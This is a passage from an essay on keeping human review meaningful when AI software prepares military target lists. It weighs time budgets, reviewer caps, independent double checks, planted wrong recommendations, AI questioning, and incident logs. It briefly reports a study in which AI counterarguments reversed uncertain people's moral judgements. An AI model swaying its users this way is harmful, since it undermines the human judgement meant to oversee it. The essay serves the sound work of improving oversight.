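*H* and *D* are also hard to put on one scale. In the missile example, waiting could kill the crew's own shipmates, while firing wrongly could kill foreign passengers. Counting every death equally is a moral choice, and a frightened crew may not make it. Some harms are not deaths. Summers imagines an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret talks about a ceasefire. A lawful strike on him could end the talks, and checking his identity would not catch that mistake. Summers explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether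 "we could" strike and a policy adviser considers whether "we should". A commander also cannot use the formula to excuse skipping a check that the law treats as feasible.

### An enemy that will not wait

Many officers doubt they can accept any extra delay. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports a 2025 panel at which Major General Rupert Jones described war as a race to make better and quicker decisions than the enemy. He thought the faster side would probably gain momentum even if its decisions were imperfect. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu compared war with stock trading, which people largely leave to computers. He said insisting on a person in the loop as war speeds up was "a choice to lose".

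They are right about an artillery crew that has minutes to fire and move. But most planned targets are not urgent. The American air planning cycle that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe takes 72 hours, and its target list closes 36 hours before the attack. A 20-minute check on the warehouse during those 36 hours need not delay the attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want AI to shorten the cycle and make late additions easier. That would help against a launcher that has just appeared, but it is seldom necessary for a building.

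Dear's comparison is also weak because traders soon learn whether a trade made money, while officers seldom get such feedback. Dear would give machines authority only where they outperform people in tests, and no test can score judgements of proportionality.

### Spending saved time on review

If software prepares a list in minutes instead of hours, a headquarters can keep the old deadline and give the saved time to reviewers. The attack then happens no later than it would have without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that assigning weapons and aircraft to targets, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take only a few. If this freed five planners for ten hours each on a day with 300 targets, the headquarters would gain ten minutes of review per target. The planners would first need training in reading satellite images, because scheduling aircraft does not teach that skill.

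The main danger is that a headquarters will cut staff to match the hours AI saves, leaving none of those hours for extra review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the people AI frees from scheduling to concentrate on oversight and review, but they also expect the total number of staff to fall.

Better review tools may speed up review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Reviewers found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A headquarters that evaluated such a screen by asking staff whether they liked it would probably overestimate its effect on accuracy.

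Reviewers also need time to check what the software leaves off the screen. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes software that decides which options a commander sees. He distinguishes this "triage trap" from automation bias because the commander never sees the options it leaves out. In one training exercise, software was monitoring a hotel's cameras. When a man in a simple disguise left by a side exit with his head down, the software moved that camera's pictures down its list. An analyst later rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk.

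Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when systems must show rival explanations, alternative targets or their own uncertainty. For the warehouse, the screen might show "rocket depot" and "food distributor" side by side, with the evidence for each. Reading both takes longer, and the software still determines which rivals appear. A headquarters could partly guard against this by having analysts check a random sample of sites the software ranked too low to display. Talbert offers reasons and examples for his proposals, but no experiment.

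### Caps on targets per reviewer

A cap on how many targets one person may decide on in an hour prevents a higher quota from using up the time saved. Commanders who want more strikes than the cap allows must add staff. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that the US Air Force aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour. With a cap of six decisions per person an hour, that would require 167 reviewers on duty at once, even if they approved every target.

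The closest evidence comes from radiologists, who also search images for rare and important details. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the rate of examinations raises the risk of missed findings by 25 per cent. A radiologist who missed four findings in 100 would then miss five. By that estimate, halving the pace would prevent only one miss in five, and it would double the staff needed. AI can far more than double a reviewer's workload, so one might guess that caps would prevent more errors in targeting.

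In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, doctors handled about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. Their night reports needed correction less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The hospital also limited shifts to 12 hours and required rest before and after night work, so the lighter load may not have been the only reason for the difference. A military headquarters can enforce limits on hours without judging how difficult each target is.

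A cap on targets requires some judgement about how difficult each one is to review. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* notes that even radiologists lack a scientific way to measure workload. Six fighter jets on a runway may take a reviewer ten minutes, while one apartment block may take all afternoon. If every target counts equally towards the cap, staff reviewing the apartment block will fall behind and feel pressure to hurry. Commanders could give difficult targets more weight, but somebody would first have to identify them.

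### Independent checks by people and software

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If the conditions were otherwise similar, the second nurse prevented about 29 per cent of the errors, which would make *c* about 0.29. The researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered in practice. A second check also adds work and can make each nurse feel less responsible and rely on the other.

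Many second checks are not independent. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, nurses in one observational study did more than 90 per cent of the required double checks, but only about 1 per cent were fully independent. In most cases, what the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine directly with the original order before learning the first nurse's conclusion.

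In targeting, the second reviewer would have to return to the video, calls and pictures without seeing the first reviewer's opinion or the software's label. This applies the answer-first design to a second person. It roughly doubles the review time, so a headquarters might reserve it for targets near civilians. Talbert wants one person to find a target and another to authorise the strike, which is already usual in American dynamic targeting. That separation does little if the second person starts by reading the first one's conclusion. Talbert would also hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, but the analyst would still see the recommendation and could anchor on it.

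A second AI system can check targets much faster. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on psychology papers with 100 planted errors. Different language models caught surprisingly different errors, and a military would want a second system to catch errors that the first one missed. The models found the first, basic errors too easily, so the test's designer had to make harder ones, partly by deleting important information from the papers. A target folder with no recent picture presents a similar problem.

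The test did not measure false alarms. If a second system wrongly questioned one target in ten, a busy headquarters would have 100 extra investigations for every 1,000 targets, and reviewers might start dismissing the system's warnings. As with Hill and Blair's cross-checks, agreement is also weak evidence if both systems use the same outdated record. The checks that Palantir added to Maven after Minab partly serve as a second system, but they belong to the same product.

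### Practice with deliberately wrong advice

Airport security staff practise on fake threats while they work. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was fake, and that those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

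A headquarters could do the same with wrong recommendations. It might insert one for every 50 real ones, such as a "barracks" whose folder contains a picture of a playground, which would add 2 per cent to the workload. The reviewer would learn at once whether she had caught it, something she seldom learns about real targets. Commanders would also get an estimate of *c* for each reviewer. In a live queue, the software would have to block every fake before it could reach an aircrew, and people could die if it failed. Simulated shifts are safer, though reviewers may be more alert when they know nobody can die.

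There is some direct evidence that this kind of practice works. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial system with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although the training did not remove the problem entirely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, so reviewers should probably see its mistakes before a long run of successes. CSET recommends formal qualifications for people who use decision support in lethal operations, and the qualifying examination could include wrong advice.

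Realistic fakes are hard to make. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that artificial-looking images could make the airport system less effective, because screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the guns. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that planted errors measure only whether people catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A team that planted misidentified vehicles every week might have learned nothing about whether it would notice a record that was nine years out of date. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may also start rejecting good recommendations.

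### AI that questions the user's reasoning

Summers's most ambitious idea is to use AI as a "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses in a plan. It would continuously test recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while officers work. It could also find similar past cases and warn that a strike might offend an ally. For the warehouse, it might show officers the question, "What would you expect to see here if this were a food store?" Summers thinks this could make oversight better than unaided human review while keeping up with the software. But he acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time it saved. If each exchange took one minute, 1,000 targets would take almost 17 extra hours of staff time.

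The evidence on AI that questions or challenges its users is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from an AI made people more accurate in their decisions but worse at judging when to rely on the AI. The questions also added to their mental load, which would be a particular problem for a tired reviewer. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes a study in which an AI devil's advocate had little effect on how well groups used AI advice. People tended to treat it as a person, and the researchers suspected this made them feel challenged and less willing to discuss its points.

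An AI that is too persuasive may be worse than one that people ignore. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that AI counterarguments could reverse people's judgements in moral dilemmas that have no correct answer. People changed their minds more often when they had little confidence in their decision or found the dilemma difficult. An officer who hesitates over a lawful but doubtful strike is in that position, and an AI built to challenge every decision might argue her out of it. A safer AI would point to missing evidence and ask questions without arguing for a conclusion.

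Such a system can only flag concerns it has information about. The secret ceasefire talks in Summers's example are unlikely to appear in a targeting database, and the few officials who know of them may not want them there. The policy adviser would still have to know about the talks and have time to speak.

Talbert proposes a quicker way to make officers examine their reasoning. Before authorising a strike, the decision-maker states in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and if she can't, she waits. At 20 seconds a sentence, 1,000 targets would take about five and a half hours of staff time. Officers could paste the same sentence into every file, and Talbert accepts that people under pressure will find such workarounds. He also objects to screens on which approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five, and making the two equally easy would barely slow decisions.

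### Logs, incident reports and responsible AI officers

Software can log most of what it does without delaying anyone, but the American military has not always recorded basic facts. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Department of War said it could not determine whether AI played a part in reported strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. Summers contrasts this kind of opacity with the inquiry into the 2021 Kabul strike, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators could learn from that mistake because they could follow the reasoning behind it.

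CSET wants units to record both software flaws and user errors. The full report by Probasco and colleagues recommends a central collection that users and researchers can search, and asks militaries to consider publishing some of the reports. Combining reports from several headquarters may reveal a pattern in mistakes that each headquarters sees only once. The reports could also improve estimates of *p*, provided that someone finds out afterwards what each strike hit. Otherwise, wrong recommendations in a log may look the same as correct ones.

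In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that every log preserve the AI's written reasoning, although that text may not show what produced the recommendation. They also want a named person to answer for each engagement. This could prevent responsibility from being spread across so many reviewers that no one is accountable, but it could also make people hide mistakes. A military that wants honest incident reports probably has to keep them separate from discipline, except where someone was reckless.

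The careful human review they demand at every stage of the targeting cycle would take far more time than logging. At five minutes for each of the six phases, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 people on duty around the clock for a day.

Somebody also has to read the reports. CSET recommends that each unit have a responsible AI officer, modelled on the safety officers many units already have. The officer would teach colleagues about the systems, pass on news of problems and report incidents to higher command. CSET also wants units to renew their certification regularly, and the officer could run the planted-error tests for this. After a model update, the officer could remind reviewers not to rely on their experience with the old model.

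The proposal requires one post per unit and some training, and adds almost no delay to individual decisions. CSET argues by analogy with safety officers and does not report a trial. A junior officer may find it hard to tell a commander to stop using the system that produces most of the target list, and a commander can leave the officer out of planning, as happened to the civilian-harm team before Minab. The officer would have more authority if commanders needed the officer's signature before using a new model for targeting and had to record their reasons for overruling a refusal.
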